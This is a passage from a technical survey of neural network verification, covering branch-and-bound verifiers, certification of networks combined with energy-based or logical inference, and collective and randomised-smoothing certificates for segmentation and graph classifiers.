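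The order of the cases matters when the property is false, because one counterexample ends the search. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. They judge this by how far the bound is below zero and how many neurons the verifier has already split. In their worked example, the usual order requires two extra bound computations on a less promising case before it reaches a counterexample.

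On 690 problems from five networks, their tool was up to 25 times as fast as earlier tools on MNIST and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Most of the benefit came on problems with a counterexample, because the verifier has to finish every case when the property holds.

### Results and network sizes in 2026

In the 2026 verification competition, the best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

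Ladner and colleagues report results for each benchmark, including these for α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved | Proofs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
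| Image generators with a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 8 |

The first row shows the progress in exact verification. According to Salman and colleagues, Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change for one input to a network with 5 inputs and 300 neurons. The collision-avoidance networks are that size, and in 2026 three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of about two minutes per property.

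The CIFAR-100 problems are a better guide to image networks, because every input value can vary. The designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, so the 127 proofs needed more than a single pass of linear bounds. Each of the two networks had 100 problems, so at least 27 of the proofs are for the larger one, which has about 3.8 million parameters. The image generators are larger, but their input sets are much simpler because only five numbers vary, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty.

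Some problems remain difficult even for networks trained to be easy to certify. In a benchmark of 60 such problems, chosen to include many that had been slow to solve or had timed out, α,β-CROWN solved 38. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that uses an attack and linear bounds without branching, found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

The organisers check each reported counterexample by running it through the network. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the specification exactly. The output may miss it by up to 0.0001 without a penalty, but such a counterexample can't overturn another tool's finding that the property holds. A tool that reports that a property holds doesn't yet have to supply a proof that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. For labelling, a dual solution already serves as such a proof.

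### Energies that are themselves networks

So far, the network has computed the scores and a fixed formula has combined them into an energy. Structured prediction energy networks, which Belanger and McCallum introduced in 2016, also use a neural network to compute the energy, taking an image and a labelling and outputting a single number. To choose a labelling, the system lets each label take fractional values and lowers the energy by gradient descent.

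For a Potts model, the relaxed problem is a linear program. With a network as the energy, it can be nonconvex. Suppose one pixel has a label $y$, which is 0 for road and 1 for kerb, and the energy for a fixed image is

$$E(y)=y-1.5\,\max(0,\,2y-1).$$

Road has energy 0 and kerb has −0.5, so kerb is better. But below $y=1/2$ the energy rises with $y$, so gradient descent from $y=0.4$ moves to 0 and returns road.

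The methods for bounding scores can also bound the energy, with the labels as the network's inputs. The sum $2y-1$ lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line limits the neuron's output to at most $y$. The energy is then at least $y-1.5y=-0.5y$, which is at least −0.5. Kerb's energy is −0.5, so the bound proves that kerb is optimal even though the search did not find it.

Such a proof is hard to find in general. The 3-SAT output $G$ is an energy of this kind if its inputs are binary node labels. Finding its relaxed minimum is as hard as solving the formula, and no finite approximation factor is possible unless P = NP.

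The relaxed problem is easy if all weights after the first layer are non-negative, because the energy is then a convex function of the labels and standard methods find its minimum. But that minimum may lie at fractional labels. For example, the energy $\max(0,2y-1)+\max(0,1-2y)$ is 1 for both labels and 0 at $y=1/2$, so a verifier that relies on the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0, even though the true minimum is 1. Branching on the label gives the exact minimum, because each case fixes $y$. With many nodes, the number of cases can double with every label, so the verifier again needs good bounds to rule out most of them early.

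## Verifying a network together with its inference step

A verifier can prove claim (c) for the whole system by first bounding the network's scores and then showing that the labelling holds for all scores within those bounds. But this treats each score as if it could vary independently of the others. The alternative is to treat the network and the labelling as one optimisation problem, which is more precise but harder to solve. The formulation below and its road and kerb examples are derived from the earlier definitions, not from a published verifier.

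### One problem for both halves

Let $t$ be the network's input, $T$ the set of allowed inputs, and $E_t$ the energy with the scores that the network computes from $t$. The verifier needs the value of

$$\min_{t\in T}\;\min_{y}\;\big[E_t(y)-E_t(\hat y)\big].$$

This is never above zero, because $y$ may equal $\hat y$. If it is zero, $\hat y$ is a best labelling for every allowed input. To allow up to $r$ wrong labels, it is enough to show that every labelling that differs from $\hat y$ at more than $r$ nodes has higher energy than $\hat y$.

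For a single rival, this is an ordinary network verification query. If the edge costs are fixed, the difference in energy is a constant plus a signed sum of the network's outputs. The verifier adds this sum to the network as one more linear layer and bounds its output. But with $L$ labels and $n$ nodes there are $L^n-1$ rivals, or about $10^{30}$ for two labels and 100 pixels.

### What separate score ranges lose

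Suppose a network gives a pixel the cost $1+s$ for road and $1.5+s$ for kerb, where $s$ depends on the brightness of the image and can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The cost of kerb is then 0.5 higher than the cost of road for every input. But a verifier that receives only the range of each cost, 0 to 2 for road and 0.5 to 2.5 for kerb, can't certify road, because it has to compare road at 2 with kerb at 0.5.

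The remedy is to bound the difference between the two scores instead of each score. Linear bound propagation does this easily, because the $s$ terms cancel before it searches for the worst input. For a whole labelling, the verifier sets the cost of $\hat y$'s label to 0 at each node, sets the cost of every other label to the proven lower bound on its difference from that label, and then proves claim (a) for these costs. This is sound because the difference between two labellings' energies depends only on such score differences and the edge costs. It also needs only 19 million bounds for a million pixels with 20 labels, instead of 40 million.

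Differences at single nodes still miss links between nodes. Take two pixels joined by a Potts edge of weight 5, and a network with one input $t$ between 0 and 1:

| | Road | Kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | $t$ | $1-t$ |
| Pixel 2 | $1-t$ | $t$ |

Road–road and kerb–kerb both have energy 1 for every $t$, and the mixed labellings have energy at least 5, so road–road is always a best labelling, tied with kerb–kerb. But at each pixel alone, the energy of kerb can be 1 lower than that of road. A test that adds these two bounds treats both differences as if they occurred at once, so it puts kerb–kerb 2 below road–road and fails.

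### Products of scores and label fractions

To cover all rivals at once, the verifier can replace the rival labelling with the fractions $x(u,i)$ of the local LP. The rival's node cost becomes

$$\sum_u\sum_i c_t(u,i)\,x(u,i).$$

This expression is linear in either the scores or the fractions when the other is fixed, but it is neither convex nor concave when both vary. Replacing the network with a linear relaxation doesn't change this, because the products of scores and fractions remain.

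The standard relaxation of a product is due to McCormick. If $c$ lies between $\ell$ and $h$, and $x$ between 0 and 1, it replaces $cx$ with a new variable $w$ that satisfies

$$w\ge \ell x,\qquad w\ge hx+c-h,\qquad w\le hx,\qquad w\le \ell x+c-\ell.$$

Each constraint comes from multiplying two nonnegative numbers. For example, $(h-c)(1-x)\ge0$ gives the second. When $x$ is 0 or 1, the constraints force $w=cx$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $w$ can be too low by up to $(h-\ell)/4$.

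In the two-pixel example, suppose $t=1/2$ and both pixels are split evenly between road and kerb. The four products $cx$ are each 1/4 and add up to 1, which is the true minimum. The McCormick constraints allow all four to be 0. The edge also contributes 0 because the two pixels have the same fractions, so the relaxed minimum is 0. The true minimum is therefore not within any finite factor of the relaxed one. The network here is linear and the local LP is exact for any fixed $t$, so the entire gap comes from relaxing the products.

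The proof of the factor 2 for Potts models also fails here. With Kleinberg and Tardos's rounding, the expected node cost equals the sum of the products $cx$, which for fixed scores is exactly the node cost in the LP. The joint relaxation counts only $w$, which can be lower, and the rounding cannot make up the difference. Better relaxations can't restore a finite factor for all networks either unless P = NP, because even a single node with one label rules it out when its score is the 3-SAT output $G$ from the previous section.

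The verifier can still improve the bound by splitting into cases. These are lower bounds on a rival's energy minus that of road–road, whose true value is 0:

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Separate score ranges, or differences at each pixel | −2 |
| McCormick relaxation | −1 |
| McCormick, with separate cases for $t$ below and above 1/2 | −0.5 |
| McCormick, with separate cases for the label of pixel 1 | 0 |
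| Messages that depend on the input | 0 |

The last row uses the dual bound $B(\phi)$ with messages that depend on $t$. The messages move $1-2t$ from the cost of kerb at pixel 1 to the cost of kerb at pixel 2 through the edge, so both labels cost $t$ at pixel 1 and $1-t$ at pixel 2. The bound is then 1 for every $t$. In general, a verifier could encode a fixed number of message-passing steps as extra layers of the network. The extended network would output a lower bound on the least energy, and one ordinary query could compare it with the energy of $\hat y$. This might work poorly on large graphs because the extra layers contain many minima that the verifier must also relax.

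### Markov logic networks

In *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) certify networks followed by a different kind of inference. Several neural networks, called sensors, each estimate the probability of one statement, such as "this is a cat" or "this is an animal". A Markov logic network then combines these estimates using weighted rules, such as "a cat is an animal". It assigns a probability to each combination of true and false statements, with higher probabilities for combinations that fit the sensors' estimates and obey the rules.

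This is an energy model with two labels per node, but the system returns the probability that one chosen statement is true, rather than the labelling of least energy. That probability is $Z_1/Z_2$, where $Z_2$ is the total weight of all labellings and $Z_1$ is the total weight of those in which the statement is true. Certification starts with randomised smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of its input to get a range for each sensor's probability. The verifier then bounds $Z_1/Z_2$ over all combinations of values in those ranges, so it ignores any links between the sensors' probabilities.

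Bounding $Z_1/Z_2$ is hard in general. Yang and colleagues prove that checking whether the output can move by more than a given amount is at least as hard as estimating the output. They multiply the weight of every labelling in which the statement is true by $e^\beta$. As $\beta$ changes, the output follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest where the true and false cases have equal total weight. A program that checks robustness can measure the steepness at any $\beta$ and so find this point, which gives the ratio of the two totals. Inference in general Markov logic networks is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, so checking robustness is #P-hard.

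Their method assumes that the verifier can compute $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ exactly. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the change in sensor $i$. For any numbers $\lambda_i$,

$$\max_{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{Z_1(\epsilon)}{Z_2(\epsilon)}\;\le\;\max_{\epsilon}\Big[\ln Z_1(\epsilon)+\sum_i\lambda_i\epsilon_i\Big]-\min_{\epsilon'}\Big[\ln Z_2(\epsilon')+\sum_i\lambda_i\epsilon'_i\Big].$$

This is the same technique as the Lagrangian decomposition of a ReLU network, with the $\lambda_i$ as multipliers. The quality of the bound depends heavily on $\lambda$. For example, if a single sensor has probability 0.5, there are no rules, and its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, can move by up to 1, the true maximum is 0.73. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives a bound of 1.99, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1, while $\lambda=-1$ gives exactly 0.73.

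To keep the search simple, the algorithm tries only $\lambda_i\ge0$ and $\lambda_i\le-1$, and sets each $\epsilon_i$ to one end of its range. The rule for $\lambda_i\le-1$ is correct if $\epsilon_i$ is a change in the log-odds, because $\ln Z_1$ and $\ln Z_2$ then rise at a rate between 0 and 1. But the lemma defines $\epsilon_i$ as a change in the probability, and the rate can then be 4 or more, so a sound implementation has to convert the ranges to log-odds first.

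The method requires exact sums, so it only works for graphs of small treewidth or rules designed to make the sums easy. For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, Yang and colleagues give a separate procedure and prove that it is tight.

Their main experiment used 18 kinds of primate from the ImageNet photographs and seven broader groups, such as apes and lemurs, with one sensor for each. The rules state which groups contain which animals and which exclude each other. The attacker can change the input of only a randomly chosen share of the sensors. These are the percentages of cases that were provably correct, with smoothing noise of 0.5:

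| Size of change | Sensors under attack | With rules | Single network, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 82.9% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 73.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

The comparison favours the system with rules. The single network is evidently under attack in every case, since it is right on 93.7% of unattacked images and its certified figure barely changes with the share of sensors under attack. In the first row, only one in ten sensors in the system with rules is under attack. The table also doesn't cover the case where all the sensors look at the same photograph, so that a change to it reaches all of them.

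There is also a discrepancy in the results. In the first row, 94.5% of cases had a provably stable answer, so 11.6% were stable but wrong. These cases should be wrong without an attack too, because a sound range includes the answer for the unchanged image. But the reported error rate without an attack is 5.7%. Either the two figures cover different cases or some of the ranges are too narrow.

A second experiment did attack every sensor, but it changed the sensors' probabilities directly instead of their inputs, so it is closer to a test of claim (b). Three language models extracted a share price, its percentage change and its direction from news articles, and the rules required these three values to be consistent. When the confidence in each sensor's top answer fell by 0.5, the system was provably right in 100% of cases with the rules and 94.7% without them. When it fell by 0.9, the figures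 were 58.8% and 38.4%.

### CARE: replacing exact inference with a network

Exact inference in a Markov logic network can take time exponential in the number of sensors. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a graph neural network to approximate it using a form of mean-field inference. The graph has a node for each statement and an edge between statements that share a rule, so the running time grows linearly with the number of edges. Training alternates between fitting the graph network to the current rule weights and adjusting the rule weights with the graph network fixed.

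An approximation of this kind gives no valid bound on the exact result, but CARE doesn't require one. It applies randomised smoothing to the sensors and the graph network together, as if they were one classifier, so the certificate covers the system as it runs, including any errors in its inference. However, the guarantee is only statistical, with 99.9% confidence from 10,000 noisy samples per image in the animal experiment. It also covers only the main answer, such as the species, and not the full set of labels.

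Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on animal photographs, images of words, road signs and PDF files that might contain malware. The table shows provably correct answers, next to the best earlier result that they cite and to a single network trained on the same extra labels without rules:

| Task | Size of change | CARE | Best earlier result cited | Extra labels, no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 animal species | 2.0 | 61.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
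| 50 words | 0.5 | 73.6% | 24.8% | 11.8% |
| 12 road signs | 0.4 | 84.4% | 83.3% | 81.3% |
| PDF malware | 7 features | 54.5% | 22.6% | 53.8% |

The extra labels explain nearly all of the gain for PDF files, where the rules add only 0.7 points, but the labels alone don't explain the gain for animals and words. The gain also depends on having many sensors. The full animal system uses 85 attributes (such as "furry"), 28 broader groups and 1,590 rules. In a separate test with only 10 of the extra sensors, the certified accuracy at the same size of change was 29.2%, below the best earlier result.

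### COLEP: exact inference with circuits

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) keeps the inference exact by compiling the rules into probabilistic circuits, which are graphs of additions and multiplications. One pass through a circuit gives both $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. A formula then turns the ranges of the sensors' probabilities into a range for the output, without a search over $\lambda$.

In their example, an attacker has altered a speed-limit sign so that the main network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9. A second network correctly gives "octagon" a probability of 0. The rule "a stop sign is an octagon" has weight $w$, and the corrected probability of a stop sign is

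$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1\,e^{w}}.$$

With $w=1.5$, the value in the experiments, this is 0.67. The rule makes the wrong answer less likely, but reversing it would take a weight above 2.2. If the attacker can also raise the octagon probability to 0.3, the highest possible value for "stop sign" becomes 0.80. The formula gives this exact bound if the two ranges end at 0.9 and 0.3. With more rules, the formula can use the low end of a sensor's range in one sum and the high end in the other, so the bound is still sound but looser.

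COLEP uses these ranges for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible classes instead of one. Conformal prediction uses a sample of labelled data to choose the size of the sets, so that the correct class is in the set for, say, 90% of new inputs. Kang and colleagues prove that the 90% guarantee still holds for attacked inputs if COLEP allows for the worst change when it chooses the size of the sets. They also prove that the guarantee for ordinary sets drops to a lower figure, which COLEP can compute. This figure was higher for COLEP than for an earlier method without rules on road signs, animals and small colour photographs, at all three sizes of attack tested. However, the guarantee is an average over inputs, so it doesn't provide the proof about the output for a particular image that claim (c) requires.

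### Neuro-symbolic verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Systems that combine neural networks with logical rules are known as neuro-symbolic. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, give the example of a car with two networks that see the same camera image. One estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if either hazard is present. The probability that the system obeys the rule is

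$$P(\text{brake})+P(\text{accelerate})\,\big(1-P(\text{red light})\big)\big(1-P(\text{car in front})\big).$$

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, this is 0.724. The verifier has to show that this value stays above 0.5 for every small change to the image.

The expression is linear in each probability separately, so if each has its own range, the minimum lies where every probability is at one end of its range. With $n$ probabilities, there are $2^n$ such combinations of endpoints, or corners, to check. Manginas and colleagues prove that finding the exact bounds from the rules is NP<sup>#P</sup>-hard, since it combines this search with a counting problem at each corner. Compiling the rules into a circuit in advance removes the counting from later queries, but the search remains NP-hard.

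Even the exact minimum over the corners can be too low, because the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1. Suppose the probability of braking lies between 0.6 and 0.8, of accelerating between 0.2 and 0.4, of a red light between 0.5 and 0.7, and of a car in front between 0.7 and 0.9. The lowest corner combines 0.6 for braking with 0.2 for accelerating, which is impossible, and gives 0.606 instead of the true minimum of 0.612. This small loss has the same cause as the one in the brightness example.

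Their method joins the networks and the circuit into one graph and gives it to an existing network verifier. If the verifier uses linear bounds, it can keep links between the networks' outputs. Their scaling experiment, which adds handwritten digits, used interval arithmetic and so lost these links. They report that the method scales exponentially better than exact solvers, and they used it to verify a driving rule for two six-layer networks on a real dataset.

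*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, cites a verifier for segmentation networks and several neuro-symbolic verifiers for autonomous systems. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) states that guarantees from network verification often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. Both problems appear in the systems above, in the simplifying assumption that inference is exact and in the heavy computation needed to search over corners.

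### Attacks on collective classification

An older line of work puts the attack and the labels into a single optimisation problem. It studies collective classification, which labels all the nodes of a graph jointly, using associative Markov networks. These are similar to Potts models but give a higher score when neighbouring nodes have the same label. Torkamani and Lowd (2013) studied attacks on node features and left attacks on links as an open problem. *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* (Zhou and Vorobeychik, 2020) addresses that problem.

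In their model, the node scores are linear functions of the features, and an attacker may delete a limited number of links. The attacker seeks the combination of deletions and rival labelling that does the most harm. Each link adds to the objective a product of three zero-one variables, which indicate whether one end has label $k$, whether the other end does, and whether the link still exists. The program replaces this product with a variable $z$ that may not exceed any of the three. Since the attacker maximises and the weights are never negative, $z$ equals the smallest of the three, which is the same as their product when all are zero or one. Letting all the variables take fractional values gives a linear program.

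When its solution is integral, the relaxation is exact, and training against it finds the best weights for the worst attack. Otherwise the program overestimates the harm. To bound the overestimate, Zhou and Vorobeychik adapt Kleinberg and Tardos's rounding so that it chooses labels and deletions together. With $K$ labels, the probability that a link survives with label $k$ at both ends is at least $z/(K+4)$. On average, the rounded attack therefore keeps at least $1/(K+4)$ of the value of the objective's product terms and the full value of its other terms.

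For two labels, that is one sixth, so the bound on the error in the training objective is five sixths of the number of links, multiplied by the largest link weight and a training constant. This is only a sixth lower than a trivial bound. The rounding also respects the limit on deletions only on average, and the proof doesn't cover runs that delete too many links.

The experiments measured accuracy under attack on four graphs of documents, web pages and scientific papers, each with about 850 to 1,200 nodes and two labels. Changing a small share of the links made the ordinary model less accurate than a classifier that ignores links. The robustly trained model remained more accurate than that classifier even when the attacker changed a relatively large share. The experiments tested particular attacks, so they don't certify any single output.

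The same linear program could produce certificates, by a short derivation that replaces the correct labels in the objective with the returned labelling $\hat y$ and removes the term that counts wrong labels. If the program's maximum is then zero, no permitted deletion makes another labelling score higher than $\hat y$, which proves claim (c) for attacks on links. This works without a neural network between the attack and the inference step, because the attacker changes the links directly and the node scores stay fixed.

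No published system appears to use an approximation factor for metric labelling to derive a certificate about a neural network's inputs. Zhou and Vorobeychik come closest, but their factor applies to a training objective with linear scores. Yang and colleagues rely on exact inference, as does COLEP, and CARE certifies its approximate inference only by sampling.

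## Certifying many labels against one perturbation

Most segmentation networks and graph classifiers have no joint inference step, so their labels are linked only through the shared input. Claim (c) then reduces to counting how many labels one permitted change to the input can flip.

A verifier can certify each label separately and count the failures. That count is a sound value for $r$, but it is often far too high. Suppose three labels depend on three separate parts of the input. An attacker can flip a label by changing its part by 2, and the changes across all parts can total at most 3. The attacker can flip any one of the labels, so a verifier that checks them separately certifies none. But flipping two would require a total change of 4, so any one attack leaves at least two labels unchanged.

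In general, let $f_n(x)$ be the label that the system gives node $n$ on input $x$, and let $x'$ range over the allowed inputs. Then

$$\max_{x'}\sum_n \mathbf 1[f_n(x')\ne f_n(x)]\;\le\;\sum_n\max_{x'}\mathbf 1[f_n(x')\ne f_n(x)].$$

On the right side, the attacker may use a different input against each label, whereas on the left the attacker must use the same input against all of them. A certificate that bounds the left side directly is called collective.

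### A program for the attacker's budget

Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, describe such a certificate, which first appeared in 2021. Their main application is node classification, where each node has a list of attributes (for an article, the words it contains) and the attacker may change a limited number of them across the whole graph. The method has four steps:

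1. For each label $n$, find the smallest number of changes, $p_n$, that a single-label certificate can't rule out.
2. Find the label's receptive field $F_n$, the part of the input that can affect it. In a graph neural network with two layers, this is every node within two links.
3. When testing the label, count only the changes inside $F_n$. This is sound because undoing all the other changes would leave the label as it is.
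4. Find the placement of changes that defeats the most certificates.

The last step is an integer program. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$, let $t_n$ be 1 if the certificate for label $n$ fails, and let $B$ be the budget. The program is

$$\max\sum_n t_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{m\in F_n} b_m\ge p_n t_n,\qquad \sum_m b_m\le B,$$

where each $b_m$ is a whole number and each $t_n$ is 0 or 1. Its maximum is a valid $r$. Further linear constraints can limit the changes at each node or the number of nodes that the attacker controls. If the attacker can make several kinds of change, such as deleting both attributes and links, a list of the smallest uncertified combinations takes the place of $p_n$.

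The integer program is too slow for large graphs, so Schuchardt and colleagues let all the variables take fractional values. This only adds to the attacker's options, so the maximum can rise but not fall, and the certificate stays sound. In the three-label example, the attacker can now spend 1 on each part and half-flip every label, for a total of 1.5. The linear program therefore proves that at least 1.5 labels are safe. The number of safe labels must be whole, so the verifier can round this up to 2, the exact answer.

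### When the relaxation loses less than one label

This rounding always gives the exact answer if the labels depend on separate parts of the input and the total budget is the attacker's only limit. The linear program then flips labels in order of how much budget each requires, starting with the smallest, until too little remains to flip the next one, and uses the remainder to flip a fraction of that label. An attacker who must flip whole labels does best by flipping the same labels without the fraction, so the program overstates the number of flips by less than one.

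This guarantee is additive. No multiplicative factor holds, because if there is a single label and flipping it requires 4 units of perturbation, a perturbation budget of 3 gives a computed value of 0.75 flips when the true number is zero.

The guarantee no longer holds when receptive fields overlap. Suppose each of the three parts now determines 100 labels instead of one. The attacker can still change only one part enough to flip its 100 labels, but the linear program allows 150 flips. The error is 50 here, and it grows with the number of labels.

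The error can also be large relative to the true count. Suppose there are 11 nodes that can each change only once, and each of the 55 pairs of nodes has a label that flips only if both nodes change. With a budget of 2 changes, only one label can flip. The linear program counts each change as half a flip for each of the 10 labels that depend on that node, so two changes give 10 flips. With $N$ nodes, the program gives $N-1$ flips, while the true count is still 1.

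Schuchardt and colleagues found that the loss on real graphs was small in the cases they could measure. For one network on the citation graph Cora-ML, the relaxation lowered the certified share by at most 4% for attribute deletions and 4.3% for link deletions. The integer program took up to 94 hours for one certificate, so they compared the two only at budgets up to 12. The gap grew slightly with the budget, and most of the method's advantage comes at much larger budgets.

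### Results on citation graphs

Citeseer is a graph of 2,110 articles with 3,668 links and six subjects. Schuchardt and colleagues trained a two-layer graph convolutional network on 20 articles per subject, used another 20 per subject for validation, and certified the remaining 1,870. They repeated this with five random splits. When the attacker could delete attributes anywhere in the graph, the collective certificate raised what they call the average certifiable radius from 7.18 deletions to 351.73. Each certificate took 0.29 seconds to compute.

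That figure is an average over budgets, weighted by the share of nodes certified at each budget, not the number of deletions a typical label withstands. A small share of nodes that stays certified at very large budgets therefore raises it a lot. A certificate that covered every node up to 10 deletions, and then only 1% of nodes up to 1,000, would score 242. Some nodes are likely to stay certified at very large budgets here, because an attacker who concentrates on one region leaves distant nodes alone. In a more direct comparison on Cora-ML, single-label certificates covered half the nodes for at most 6 attribute deletions, while the collective certificate did so for up to 39.

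The single-label certificates in these tests came from random sampling, but the method works with any kind. With certificates computed without sampling, from convex relaxations of the network's nonlinear functions, the same measure on Citeseer rose from 17.12 to 971.36. The attacker in that test could add at most 21 attributes per node.

In a two-layer network, an attacker who can add links needs only a few to bring any node within reach of any other. The receptive field of every label then has to include the whole graph, so the collective certificate is no stronger than separate ones.

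### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify a single label without looking inside the network. It replaces the network with a smoothed version, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value, runs the network many times, and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, it stays the most frequent one for every input within a Euclidean distance of

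$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy inputs by $\delta$, and this can lower the probability of an outcome only by a limited amount. In the worst case, the label changes across a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. The probability then falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\|<R$. For example, $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.75$ give $R=0.17$.

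Graphs need a different kind of noise. On Citeseer, Schuchardt and colleagues deleted each existing attribute with probability 0.6 and added each absent one with probability 0.002.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) describes using a small sample of noisy inputs to pick the label and a larger one to compute a lower bound on its probability. The samples may be unrepresentative, so each certificate has a small chance of being false. This chance is easy to control for a single label but harder to control across an image with millions of labels.

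### Testing two million pixels at once

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapts the method to whole images. Its algorithm, SegCertify, abstains at any pixel where it can't show that the top label's probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and gives all other pixels the same radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. If the complete labelling were treated as a single answer, one unstable pixel could keep any labelling from winning a clear majority, leaving the whole image with a small radius or no certificate.

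A Cityscapes street photograph has 1,024 × 2,048 pixels, about 2.1 million. If the test for each pixel could fail with probability 0.001, an image might have about 2,100 false certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.001 by the number of pixels, which limits the chance of any false certificate in the image to 0.001. With 100 samples and $\tau=0.75$, at least 98 samples must then agree on a pixel's label to certify it.

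The Holm correction gives the same protection and rejects fewer pixels. It starts with the pixel with the strongest evidence and, after each success, divides the allowed error probability by the number of pixels left. In this example, once about 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 agreeing samples are enough for the rest.

A higher threshold $\tau$ gives a larger radius but needs more samples. With 300 samples, no pixel can pass if $\tau$ is above about 0.93, even if every sample agrees. This fits the experiments of Fischer and colleagues, where accuracy fell gradually up to $\tau=0.92$ and then collapsed.

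According to the theorem for SegCertify's idealised model, the model returns the same label at every certified pixel for every image within the radius. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) repeats this claim. The proof shows only that the label remains the most probable one. Its probability may drop from above $\tau$ to just above 1/2, and the model would then abstain. An attack within the radius can therefore make the model abstain at a certified pixel, but can't make it return a different label.

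Fischer and colleagues tested 100 images from each of two data sets. In some runs the network worked on a reduced copy of the image, though the certificate always covered the full-size labelling:

| Images | Copy used | Radius | Pixels certified | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 1,024 × 2,048 | full size | 0.17 | 89% | 88% | 93 s |
| Cityscapes | full size | 0.34 | 60% | 34% | 92 s |
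| Cityscapes | half | 0.34 | 90% | 86% | 76 s |
| Cityscapes | quarter | 0.82 | 80% | 77% | 230 s |
| Pascal Context, 480 × 480 | full size | 0.17 | 78% | 55% | 19 s |
| Pascal Context | quarter | 0.82 | 39% | 10% | 33 s |

An unprotected network was 97% accurate on Cityscapes and took half a second per image. Shrinking the image helps at higher noise levels because it averages out some of the noise. A certificate doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. In the second row, 60% of the pixels had provably stable labels, but accuracy was only 34%.

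The radii are small for images of this size because they limit the total change over all pixels. If brightness values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes one colour value of one pixel by 0.17 has already reached a radius of 0.17. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image instead, the same radius allows each value to change by less than 2% of the step between adjacent levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

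### Different noise for different parts of the image

A collective program doesn't strengthen SegCertify's certificates, because they all have the same radius around the same image. A change just beyond that radius, in any direction, falls outside all of them. Receptive fields don't help much either, since modern segmentation networks commonly use information from the whole image.

But a pixel's label usually depends most on what is nearby. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, make use of this by dividing the image into a grid and smoothing each cell's labels with its own noise, weak in the cell itself and stronger further away. If input value $d$ has noise of standard deviation $\sigma_d$ and the label has probability $p$, the label is safe as long as

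$$\sum_d\frac{(x'_d-x_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2}<\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2.$$

A change close to the pixel counts for more than the same change far away, so an attacker trying to flip labels in many cells has to divide the budget among them. Because the squared changes enter these conditions linearly, an integer program of the same form as before finds the worst division. Its linear relaxation is also sound.

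Suppose one label belongs to the left half of an image and another to the right half. Each label is certified with noise of 0.2 in its own half and 1 in the other, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)=1$ for both. A change of length 0.2 in one half can defeat that half's certificate. The smallest change that can defeat both certificates has squared length 1/26 in each half, for a total length of 0.28. For perturbations of length between 0.2 and 0.28, single-label certificates therefore guarantee neither label, but the collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays the same.

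Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on 100 Pascal VOC photographs at half their original size, using a grid of 3 × 5 cells. With noise between 0.15 and 1, the single-label certificates gave no guarantees beyond a radius of 0.45. The linear program extended this limit to 1.15.

However, localised smoothing needs a separate set of noisy images for each of the fifteen cells. When both methods used 10,240 samples for each pixel's label, it gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than SegCertify for the more accurate models, but it used 153,600 noisy copies of each photograph in total. When SegCertify could use that many too, SegCertify was better over most of the range. On Citeseer, with the graph divided into five clusters, localised smoothing did better even with the same total number of samples. Labels in that graph depend more strongly on nearby nodes than pixel labels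 depend on nearby pixels.

### Attackers who add nodes to a graph

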